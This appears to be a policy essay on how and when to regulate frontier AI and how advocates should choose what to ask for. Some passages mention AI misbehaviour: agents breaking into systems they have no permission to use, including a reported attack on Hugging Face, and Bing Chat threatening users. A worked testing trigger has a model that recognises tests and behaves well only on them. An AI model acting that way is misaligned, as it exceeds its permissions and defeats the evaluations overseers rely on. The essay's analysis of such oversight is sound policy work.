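Lawmakers who regulate a young technology often target the wrong thing. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, but Winter and Bullock note that the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost immediately.

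California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, might have become outdated almost as fast. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI released its o1 model that same month. Much of o1's ability comes from computing it does while answering a question, which the bill did not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the $100 million limit would have been more or less obsolete within months.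 This is slightly overstated, since the bill would still have covered the most expensive American models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year, whatever techniques they use. This rule would be harder to dodge, because redesigning a model is easier than hiding a budget of billions. It would still not cover a small company with a cheap but dangerous model.

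Early rules can also shield large companies from competition. Suppose that complying with a law takes ten employees who cost $300,000 each. This adds 3% to the cost of a large company's $100 million training run, but 50% to the cost of a newcomer's $6 million run. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but this would also exempt the next DeepSeek.

Bad rules are also hard to remove. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023, so any correction has to compete to be one of the few bills that pass. Large companies that have already paid to comply with a bad rule may even prefer to keep it.

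The same worry applies to laws that forbid regulation. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules, with no federal rules to replace them. This would have been an extreme case of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress would have found it just as hard to undo.

National laws also have limited reach. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but he thinks traditional regulation works less well on the development of frontier models, which is global.

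### The Collingridge dilemma

A government could avoid many of these mistakes by regulating later, but it usually loses something by waiting, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 city planners could have kept cars out of town centres, but few foresaw the smog and the traffic deaths. By 1960 these harms were well known, but millions of people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

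*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, attributes much of the difficulty to the fact that the harms of innovation tend to be unforeseen, spread out, delayed and shared. Governments have tried to predict these harms through technology assessments and environmental impact assessments. According to the article, these assessments have rarely guided decisions as their inventors hoped, and some have become little more than a required procedure.

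Governments also lose power over an industry as it grows. While officials collect the evidence they need to justify a rule, a young industry may become rich enough to block it.

A government can learn about the dangers of AI earlier by testing models and requiring reports, and it can keep its power to act for longer by hiring experts and giving them legal authority in advance.

### Radical optionality

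Winter and Bullock build their strategy, which they call radical optionality, on this idea. Governments should avoid overregulating AI now and prepare to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could transform society as deeply as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form the change will take. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the capacity for it. They recommend:

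- duties to publish safety policies and to report more sensitive information to the government, with outside audits later;
- protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law;
- secure channels for sharing information between agencies, companies and allied countries;
- legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute;
- more government testing of models, and support for independent testers;
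- voluntary security standards against theft, which companies would have to meet to win federal contracts;
- better pay and faster hiring for AI experts, including a reserve corps for emergencies;
- no broad preemption of state laws before federal rules exist.

Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because they fear that a government would abuse them. They cite the US Department of War, which they think misused powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute.

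### Whether preparation is nearly free

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later dropped. It would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. Running the tests and writing up the results would have taken more work than sending the email, but the largest companies already do much of that work. The claim is therefore believable for reporting, and also for hiring, which taxpayers would pay for.

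The case that the burden is small is weaker for the other measures. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are more burdensome than reports, that badly designed reporting duties could harm innovation, and that departing employees might use whistleblower laws to take trade secrets with them. They give no figures for any of this. The burden is small partly because they left out measures that would slow companies down much. Someone who thinks frontier development is already too fast would get better information from these measures, but very little delay.

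Preparation may also make bad regulation more likely, because an agency with new staff and powers may look for reasons to use them. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, accepts this risk but considers it minor next to the danger of an uninformed government. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. That supervision protects the public less if the politicians themselves want to misuse the powers.

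Winter and Bullock use "radical" to describe the effort they want from governments, which would spend an almost unlimited amount of money and political capital on preparation. They argue that when the stakes are so high, even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth paying for. This argument has the flaw that Sunstein found in maximin, since a government cannot spend without limit on every possible catastrophe.

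Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are more selective. A low-regret measure is one that people would not be sorry they adopted if the danger turned out to be small. They want measures to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Each measure must cost little, or be useful anyway, if the danger never appears. It must not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. One of the 23 is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, also recommends investing in the state's ability to respond to uncertain AI risks.

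### How much evidence a rule should need

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, the harm may arrive before society is prepared.

Many people want to see evidence first. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt a policy that commits them heavily. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing regulation until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of older computer systems. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what he could find with a search engine, its marginal risk is small. This standard is sensible for misuse but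 less helpful for loss of control, such as an AI breaking out of a test and attacking other companies. Search engines don't do that, so there is little existing danger to subtract.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the available evidence is biased, so requiring a high standard of evidence favours inaction. Companies decide what to disclose to outsiders. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. And a good safety record may be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings.

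Casper and colleagues also compare the calls for evidence with older campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare his words with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and the two are hard to tell apart. They add that five of the seventeen authors in Bommasani's group had business ties that their article did not disclose. Several of the group have since disclosed such ties. This is a reason to check who is asking for more research, but people have also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small.

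The more useful part of their reply distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how the developer does it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing knowledge and are much less burdensome if they prove unnecessary.

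This is convincing for plain disclosure. It is less clear for a procedural rule that can become a limit, such as a permit that the government grants only if it approves of the safety report. Bommasani's group also favours disclosure, so the dispute is mainly about how much proof a limit on development requires, and neither side specifies an amount.

### How disclosure produces the missing evidence

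Without a legal duty to record risks, a company has a reason not to write down what it knows, because its records can be used against it in court. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which Ford lost in 1981, as an example of internal messages about a risk counting against a company. Lawyers therefore warn engineers to be careful about describing hazards in emails. If the law requires every developer to record its tests and accidents, keeping quiet is no longer the safe choice. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a company's records with those of its competitors, so that thin records would look careless. Their fifteen proposals include registering frontier models, reporting computing power and documenting how to shut a model down.

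Suppose companies had to report every case in which an AI agent gained access to a system without permission. The first report would only be an anecdote, but after two years officials could divide the number of cases by the hours that agents had worked and see whether the rate was rising as models improved and whether a new safeguard had lowered it. Legislators would learn more about the next generation of models from these data than from another survey of expert opinion.

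The results depend on what companies have to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends on one definition, whose scope is uncertain. If a duty covers only actual harm, companies won't have to tell officials about an escape that staff stopped before it caused any. The duty should also cover models that companies use only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would do this. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require companies to report a critical incident within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved.

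### A worked trigger

An if-then commitment is a rule that takes effect only if a stated condition occurs. People who disagree about how likely the condition is can still agree on what to do if it happens. A legislator who thinks AI agents will never get out of control loses little by voting for a rule that applies only if they do.

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains the main parts of such a rule. He wants qualified outsiders to test frontier models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block the deployment of a model that failed. A rule for loss of control might work as follows, with invented numbers:

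1. An outside tester gives the model 1,000 long tasks on a sealed computer network, and counts the runs in which it tries to break into a system it has no permission to use.
2. If there are more than ten such runs, the tester informs CAISI within a day. CAISI has 14 days to check the count, and the company can appeal to a court.
3. Once CAISI has confirmed the result, the company may not release the model or use it in its own research until it has changed the model and passed a new test.

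Suppose the model would attempt a break-in on 1.5% of real tasks. The tester should then see about 15 attempts, and the model will fail the test about 88% of the time. But if the model recognises half of the test tasks as tests and behaves well on those, the tester should see 7 or 8 attempts, and the model will fail only about 14% of the time.

The company can also improve its odds by submitting several versions of a model. A model that attempts break-ins at this rate has about a 12% chance of passing even if it never recognises a test. If the company submits five slightly different versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 47%. The rule should therefore count all of the company's attempts together.

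CAISI might also hesitate to stop a popular product, or the government might use the rule to punish a company it dislikes, which is why Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism. The test may come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A finished model that fails the test may already have been inside the company's systems for weeks, so the law should require some tests before training ends.

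Amodei would require testing of models above a computing-power threshold. This rule would have the same weakness as SB 1047 unless the law lets officials change the threshold.

### Rules that change with experience

Bennear and Wiener's *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies* defines adaptive regulation as a process that lets regulators learn from the data they collect and change a policy over time. An if-then rule fixes the response to a given result in advance, while adaptive regulation also lets officials change the rule itself. In the example, officials might review the test every six months, replace tasks that models have learned to recognise, and lower the limit of ten if companies kept reporting break-ins by models that had passed.

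*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a George Washington University paper from September 2026, recommends this as the default for new technologies because regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing. The paper draws lessons from climate policy and other fields.

The paper also describes two features of new technologies that need more than regular reviews. One is the possibility of extreme outcomes, which regulators cannot safely learn about by waiting for the first case. The paper recommends that regulators specify these outcomes early and use scenarios to plan for them. The case of the ozone layer supports this advice. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, which led people to look for it. Governments later agreed to limit the chemicals responsible.

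The other feature is that people react to regulation by evading it or turning against it, as the company in the example might by submitting five versions of its model. The paper therefore recommends that regulators also plan for harms they fail to prevent. Climate policy is similarly divided into mitigation, such as cutting emissions, and adaptation, such as building sea walls.

Flexible rules have drawbacks. Companies cannot plan as easily, and officials make decisions that voters would expect their elected representatives to make. An earlier version of SB 1047 let officials update the definition of a covered model. Winter and Bullock think the bill's sponsors probably added the fixed cost limit to reassure start-ups, giving up flexibility in exchange for support. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) favours rules that develop along with AI but warns that this approach can lead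 to insufficient oversight. If companies know much more than officials do, they may also be able to use each review to weaken the rule.

### Resilience

Regulators can make society more resilient to harm they don't prevent. Marchant and Stevens, two legal scholars, recommend relying more on resilience and less on risk analysis and precaution when nobody can predict what a technology will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. Restricting the model does little good, because a thief's request for a persuasive email looks the same as a marketer's. Email filters and safer browsers protect people whether or not the message was written with AI. Companies that make DNA to order could similarly check whether a customer is trying to build a dangerous virus.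 These defences also work when the attacker uses a downloaded or foreign model, which a national licence would not cover.

The main objection to relying on resilience is that, like compensation in court, it cannot repair an irreversible loss such as extinction or a lasting loss of control to AI. Some forms of resilience help before any loss occurs. Marchant and Stevens include in resilience procedures for detecting trouble early, and better-secured networks would make a takeover harder. But these measures help only if they are in place before the dangerous model is ready.

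Resilience often requires limits on the release of AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws unknown to the makers of the affected software. If a company had released a similar model without warning, criminals could have used it before anyone repaired the flaws. Winter and Bullock think such a release would probably have been legal. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions alone leave society fragile, but a delay of a few months can give defenders time to do the work they recommend.

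### Whether a legislature that waits can act in time

Mythos is also Amodei's main evidence in the June essay that disclosure alone is no longer enough. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and that detailed laws might have produced paperwork while missing the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in 2025. He now wants binding rules like those for aircraft, and worries that the first government responses are at least a year behind the technology. He still thinks it is too early for the tougher measures that might suit an AI as dangerous as nuclear material. Anthropic would have to obey the rules he proposes, but it could afford to comply more easily than a small competitor could.

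He changed his mind quickly by the standards of a legislature. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI abilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If a law takes two years to go from first draft to first inspection, at those rates AI abilities will meanwhile grow about elevenfold in software development and twenty-eightfold in cybersecurity. These trends may not last, but even at half the speed, a law written for today's models would first apply to much stronger ones.

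Some proposals try to work around the slowness of Congress. Marsh suggests a joint committee with expert staff and the power to summon company leaders. The committee would spend two years studying how AI might improve itself. This would help members understand the problem, but Congress as a whole would still have to vote. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer doubts that Congress will catch up and points to "soft law", meaning informal standards that companies and officials work out together. Soft law can change in weeks, but nobody can force a company to comply with it.

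In the worked example, the government could stop a dangerous model 15 days after the test, but only if Congress had already passed the rule and CAISI had people able to check the result. A legislature can therefore wait to limit development if it has first set up the reporting, the testers and the legal power to act. Winter and Bullock's list covers the first two well but has less on the power to stop a company, so Congress might still have to write that law in a hurry during an emergency.

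A legislator who fears a permanent mistake could vote to create the power now and have it expire after three years unless Congress renews it. She would then have to trust Congress, which passes very few laws, to renew it in time.

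## Asking for the best policy or for one that can pass

Many bills begin with a proposal that an advocate brings to a legislator. An advocate's ask is the specific measure he publicly requests. Suppose he believes that only a long halt to frontier AI development would be safe. Congress is very unlikely to pass one this year, but it might pass a law that makes companies report accidents. He has to decide which to ask for and how much to tell the legislator about the other.

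### What makes a policy feasible

A politician who calls a policy infeasible may mean that nobody could carry it out, or only that it would lose a vote today. In *Political Feasibility*, the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith roughly define a state of affairs as feasible if people could bring it about. They then apply two tests. One is yes-or-no, and a policy fails it by conflicting with a hard constraint such as logic or a law of nature. A treaty that promised the United States and China each a lead over the other would fail, because nobody could keep both promises.

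Under the other test, feasibility is a matter of degree. One policy is more feasible than another if people who tried to bring it about would be more likely to succeed, given soft constraints such as public opinion, money and existing institutions. Soft constraints lower the chance of success, but people can change them. Donald Trump's refusal to slow AI development is a soft constraint on a pause, since he could change his mind and another president will eventually replace him.

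Feasibility also depends on the date. Silva, in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, explains that the account covers both what people can do now and what they could do over time. Foreign inspectors could not check China's data centres next week, but they might in three years if engineers built monitoring devices and diplomats agreed on access. Critics object that long-range judgements ignore how little people know. Silva defends the account, but the warning is useful for AI because anyone who calls a treaty feasible by 2030 is making a forecast about two governments and a fast-changing technology.

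*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* raises a more practical objection. If feasibility means the chance of success for people who try, it leaves out whatever stops them from trying. Suppose a bill to pause frontier development would have a 60% chance of passing if Senate leaders put it to a vote, but only a 5% chance of getting that vote. By the test of degree the bill looks fairly feasible, yet its chance of becoming law is 5% of 60%, or 3%. An advocate needs both numbers to see that he should lobby the leaders before trying to win over more senators.

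### How advocates change what is feasible

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international pause, reports that a member of the European Parliament told it she agreed with its views but could not act without public support. PauseAI has an interest in telling this story because it works to build that support. But if she meant it, the obstacle was a soft constraint, which campaigners could remove by finding voters who care about the issue.

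Opinion about AI has changed quickly before. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how worry about extreme risks moved from the fringe into mainstream politics in under three years. About 60% of people supported the six-month pause that the March 2023 open letter proposed. By the end of that year, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and Britain had hosted the first global summit on AI safety. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. ChatGPT was also drawing attention to AI during this period, so it is hard to say how much of the change the advocates caused.

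Feasibility can fall just as fast. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recalls that by early 2025 the "AI Safety Summit" had become the "AI Action Summit", where US vice president JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The Trump administration also rescinded Biden's order. Anyone who had used the political mood of 2023 to rule policies in or out would have been wrong two years later.

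Voters may now be less of an obstacle than politicians, at least for moderate measures. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, found that voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, with little difference between the parties. The institute campaigns for regulation, but it presented most options with the strongest objection to them, so the support is less likely to come from hiding the drawbacks. These results suggest that advocates of safeguards mainly have to get legislators to act on what voters already think, while advocates of a ban still have to persuade voters.

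### When part of a package does harm

Legislators usually drop the parts of a proposal that cost too much or anger a powerful industry, and what survives can be worse than nothing. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition of an ideal arrangement cannot be met, meeting the others may make matters worse.

Suppose one company makes all of a country's cement, overcharges for it and pollutes a river. The ideal policy breaks up the company and taxes the pollution. If parliament breaks up the company but doesn't tax the pollution, cement becomes cheaper, builders buy more of it, and the river gets dirtier. The country may end up worse off than under the monopoly.

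Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose an advocate's ideal law limits both the release of powerful models and their use inside the companies that build them, but Congress drops the limits on internal use. Companies could then keep their strongest models to themselves and use them to build the next ones, while outsiders would see less of what the models could do. If both halves together are worth 40, the internal limits alone 25 and the release limits alone −5, the advocate should accept a law with only the internal limits but oppose one with only the release limits. He could also draft the bill so that neither half takes effect without the other.

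The theory implies that an advocate should work out what each part of a proposal would do on its own before a committee starts cutting parts. It does not show that partial measures usually do harm. A duty to report accidents, for example, is useful with or without a pause.

### A choice between two asks

The advocate can compare his two proposals by multiplying the value of each by its chance of passing. Suppose the halt is worth 100 and has a 3% chance, for an expected value of 3, and the reporting law is worth 10 and has a 40% chance, for an expected value of 4. On these invented numbers, he should ask for the reporting law.

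But passing one law changes the chance of passing the next. Suppose the reporting law would raise the later chance of a halt by 2 percentage points, because the reports reveal how often models misbehave. Those 2 points are worth 2, and he gets them only if the law passes, so the modest ask is worth 0.4 × (10 + 2) = 4.8. If the law would lower the later chance by 3 points, because legislators think they have dealt with AI, the modest ask is worth 0.4 × (10 − 3) = 2.8, which is less than the ambitious ask. The two asks are equally good if the law lowers the later chance by 2.5 points.

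The ambitious ask fails 97% of the time, so its value depends heavily on how failure affects the chance of success later. If a lost campaign for a halt makes people take the idea more seriously and raises its chance of passing later by 2 points, the ambitious ask is worth 3 + 0.97 × 2 = 4.94, slightly more than the modest ask in its best case. If the campaign makes its supporters look foolish and lowers the later chance by 1 point, the ambitious ask is worth about 2.

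| Ask | Effect on the later chance of a halt | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | none | 4 |
| Modest | passing the law raises it by 2 points | 4.8 |
| Modest | passing the law lowers it by 3 points | 2.8 |
| Ambitious | none | 3 |
| Ambitious | losing raises it by 2 points | 4.94 |
| Ambitious | losing lowers it by 1 point | about 2 |

The choice depends on these follow-on effects, which nobody has measured for AI. The other inputs are uncertain too. If the halt had a 5% chance instead of 3%, it would be worth 5 and beat the modest ask in every row, and no lobbyist can tell a 5% chance from a 3% one. The calculation is still useful because two advocates who disagree can use it to find out why. They may agree about the danger and the odds in Congress, and differ only on whether a weak law leads to a strong one.

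### The case for small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defence of small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He observed that officials cannot list every possible policy or trace all the effects of each. Instead, they compare a few options that differ slightly from existing policy, choose one, see what happens and adjust. Small steps also let people agree on a measure without agreeing on why. For example, a senator who worries about extinction and a senator who worries about fraud can both vote to require accident reports.

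A small step can also create an institution that later governments strengthen. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, it recruited leading technical staff from the AI companies to test models, and other countries set up similar bodies. If Parliament later wants binding tests, Britain will already have people who know how to run them.

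Whittlestone suggests looking for measures that reduce AI risk and also serve a goal the government already has. Her examples include AI-assisted vaccine development, better monitoring of what AI can do, and preparation for a large cyberattack. She insists that the overlap be genuine, because advocates should not promote safety policies under false pretences.

Modest campaigns also give advocates practice. Most people who understand the more extreme dangers of AI are computer scientists or philosophers, and few of them have gotten a bill through a committee. The large AI companies would notice a bill whenever it came, so waiting would not help advocates who worry that a premature campaign will alert the opposition. A bill takes months to pass, and Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI together employed about 300 federal lobbyists in 2024.

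Lindblom's method has a serious weakness here because it relies on correcting mistakes afterwards. That works for a badly designed report form but not for a model that has escaped human control. Small gains are also easy to reverse. Biden's order lasted fifteen months, and according to Transformer, the European Union is set to water down and delay its AI Act.

### The case for the full demand

Some researchers think that small steps cannot add up to enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for a moratorium lasting years, because researchers may otherwise not have enough time to solve the most important safety problems. The United States, where most frontier development happens, could begin with a short pause and settle many questions about the longer moratorium later, when more people are working on them. Safe uses, such as narrow AI systems for biology and medicine, would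 continue.

If these researchers are right, a weak law could be dangerous because it makes people complacent. A president who has signed an "AI safety act" can tell voters that the problem is solved, and journalists may move on. If Congress takes up AI safety only once in five years, a reporting law may also use up that one opportunity. This is the case in the worked example where passing the modest law lowers the later chance of a halt by 3 points.

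Supporters of the full demand also argue that there is too little time for a long series of steps. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he takes hope from the campaign against slavery in Britain. The campaigners formed a committee in 1787 to abolish the slave trade, a narrower aim than ending slavery. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and took about three more decades to abolish slavery fully. The partial victory led to a complete one, but as Transformer points out, that pace would be far too slow for anyone who expects human-level AI soon.

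A shortage of time does not always favour the ambitious ask, however, because it makes every later benefit less likely to arrive, including any help a lost campaign for a halt would give the next one. If there is a 50% chance that the dangerous model comes first, the modest ask in its best case falls from 4.8 to 4.4 and the ambitious ask in its best case falls from 4.94 to about 4, so the modest ask is now better. A shortage of time favours the ambitious ask only if the modest law would also achieve little in the time left. If that law is worth 5 instead of 10, the modest ask has an expected value of about 2 before any later benefits, and the ambitious ask is better. So the advocate has to estimate what the reporting law would do by itself within, say, three years.

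### Drafting for a crisis

The chance of passing a law changes over time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent processes. People notice problems, specialists work on solutions, and the political mood changes with elections and campaigns. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable mood coincide. It usually closes soon, because attention shifts to other issues or officials conclude they have done enough.

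Some policy windows open on a known date, such as when a law expires and Congress has to renew it. Others follow an accident or a change of government. In July 2026 the attack on Hugging Face made a problem with AI visible, and within weeks the AI Futures Project had published four ways to slow American companies. But the president opposed a slowdown, so Washington lacked the political support to apply these solutions to the problem.

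Whittlestone advises advocates to draft rules that governments would reject today but might want after an incident. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers a "last-minute wake-up", in which world leaders take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has done substantial harm. Leaders would then have little time to work out how to find the relevant chips or check that nobody was training a new model.

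Suppose there is a 20% chance that an incident makes lawmakers willing to consider the halt within a few years, and that a finished draft would then have a 30% chance of passing. The draft is worth 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, more than either ask in the worked example. These numbers are invented too, but writing a draft takes only a few lawyers and engineers, and the advocate can lobby for the reporting law in the meantime.

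Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan by itself, since the first serious incident could be the catastrophe. Crises also make bad laws easier to pass. The measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* include monitoring the computers and research activities of AI researchers. Frightened legislators might adopt such monitoring in a week and keep it for decades. That is a reason to publish a draft with these powers before a crisis, so that people can criticize it while they are calm.

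### Whether advocates must say what they want

An advocate who asks for a reporting law while privately wanting a halt to AI development is not lying. Lawyers and trade unions also ask for less than they want. But he would mislead a legislator if he said that reports would make AI safe, or if he denied wanting a halt when asked. Advocates disagree about how much of their views it is acceptable or wise to leave unsaid.

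Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who fear a catastrophe should say so openly, including those who work in policy. He thinks an advocate who mentions extinction apologetically teaches listeners that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. An advocate who presents it as a sensible concern that many scientists share is more likely, in his view, to have it taken that way. Soares relies mostly on his own experience of talking to officials and other prominent people. This is weak evidence, because people who agree to such a meeting may already be open to the idea.

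Speaking plainly can also help an advocate stay credible. If an advocate says that AI may kill everyone but asks only for a quarterly report, a legislator may reasonably doubt that the advocate believes the warning. And if the advocate hides his real aim, an opponent may find it in an old blog post and quote it at a hearing.

Moderates worry about credibility. The policy writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, argues that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Fournes, of PauseAI, claims that people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from its campaign to protect a middle-ground position. Blunt predictions can also damage credibility. An advocate who tells Congress that disaster is likely by 2028 will find it harder to get a meeting in 2029 if nothing has happened, even if the danger is real but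 comes later.

The dispute is fiercest over campaigns to pause AI development. Critics say that a pause is extremely unlikely to pass and that registers of models or security standards would do more good for the same delay. Some add that protesters who chant that company leaders are reckless make serious researchers look silly. Defenders reply that registers and tests accomplish little unless somebody can stop development when a model fails a test.

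Even a small reduction in the risk can justify a year's delay, so critics are wrong to say that a pause makes sense only to people who are almost certain of doom.

Both sides cite public opinion. PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause is "broadly popular", while the AI Policy Institute found that voters prefer safeguards to a ban. Both can be right, since a person may approve of a pause when asked about it alone but choose a milder policy when offered one.

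How an advocate brings up catastrophe also matters. In a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, found that extinction moved people to act less than any other AI harm it tested. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a message that worked with all the firm's focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, held in July and August 2026. The message began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face attack, and then turned to future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and these tested support for safety guardrails, not for a halt, but they suggest that an advocate can be open about his fear of catastrophe without starting with it.

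An advocate can therefore be candid about wanting a halt without asking for one. He could tell the legislator that he thinks development should stop, that the reporting law would not stop it, and that the reports would help her decide later. Some offices will not invite him back, but PauseAI UK shows that this approach is possible. It openly campaigns for a pause, but it also helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, wrote a memo for every member of Parliament, and planned amendments to an ordinary cybersecurity bill.

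### What radical groups do to moderate ones

A moderate advocate may hope that someone else will make an extreme demand, so that his own looks reasonable. People often call this moving the Overton window, the range of policies that the public regards as acceptable. The idea of the window comes from Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, and *Overton window* credits his colleague Joseph Lehman with developing and naming it. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* objects that Overton instead meant to get his ideas enacted by persuading people that they were good. Using extreme demands to make moderate ones look reasonable is more like the drinks menu at a cinema, where a huge cup makes the large one look sensible.

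In six survey experiments, adding an extreme proposal to a debate made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. Those experiments compared policies, but AI advocates also worry about what the public thinks of groups. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. It is positive if the moderates look better by contrast, and negative if the radicals' bad reputation spreads to them.

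Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described in the same words to everyone. The first group had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either peaceful or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was 73.15 points when the first group used such tactics and 69.31 when it used peaceful ones. This effect is small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and was the same size in the animal rights experiment.

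The radical agenda did not significantly change support for the moderates. In the climate experiment, the radical group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, while the moderate version wanted to phase them out of cars and heating over fifteen years. The result for radical agendas may be the most relevant to AI, because a call to halt AI development is a radical agenda and most people who make it are peaceful. Based on these experiments, moderates have no reason to expect such a call to help or harm them much.

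Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, used invented newspaper articles and got mixed results. British participants read about students who wanted greener university catering, and Americans read about opponents of fracking. The moderates clearly gained support in Britain but not in the United States, where the contrast instead reduced support for the radicals. The moderates did gain support among Americans who already sympathised with the cause.

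*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the largest experiment, in which a representative sample of 8,001 French people were shown protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in support for the moderates, in standard deviations |
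|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | about 1,100 | +0.14 |
| Climate | about 1,650 | +0.14 |
| University catering, Britain | 485 | +0.50 |
| Fracking, United States | 455 | +0.16, not statistically significant |
| Climate, France | 8,001 | no evidence of a gain |

Studies also disagree about whether extreme protest damages the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports that it did in three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and opposition to Trump. Simpson and colleagues found no damage to the cause. The two studies in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), which covered 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, also found none, although extreme tactics did hurt the activists' image. The French sample was more than ten times as large as those two combined, so its negative result deserves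 more weight, at least for France.

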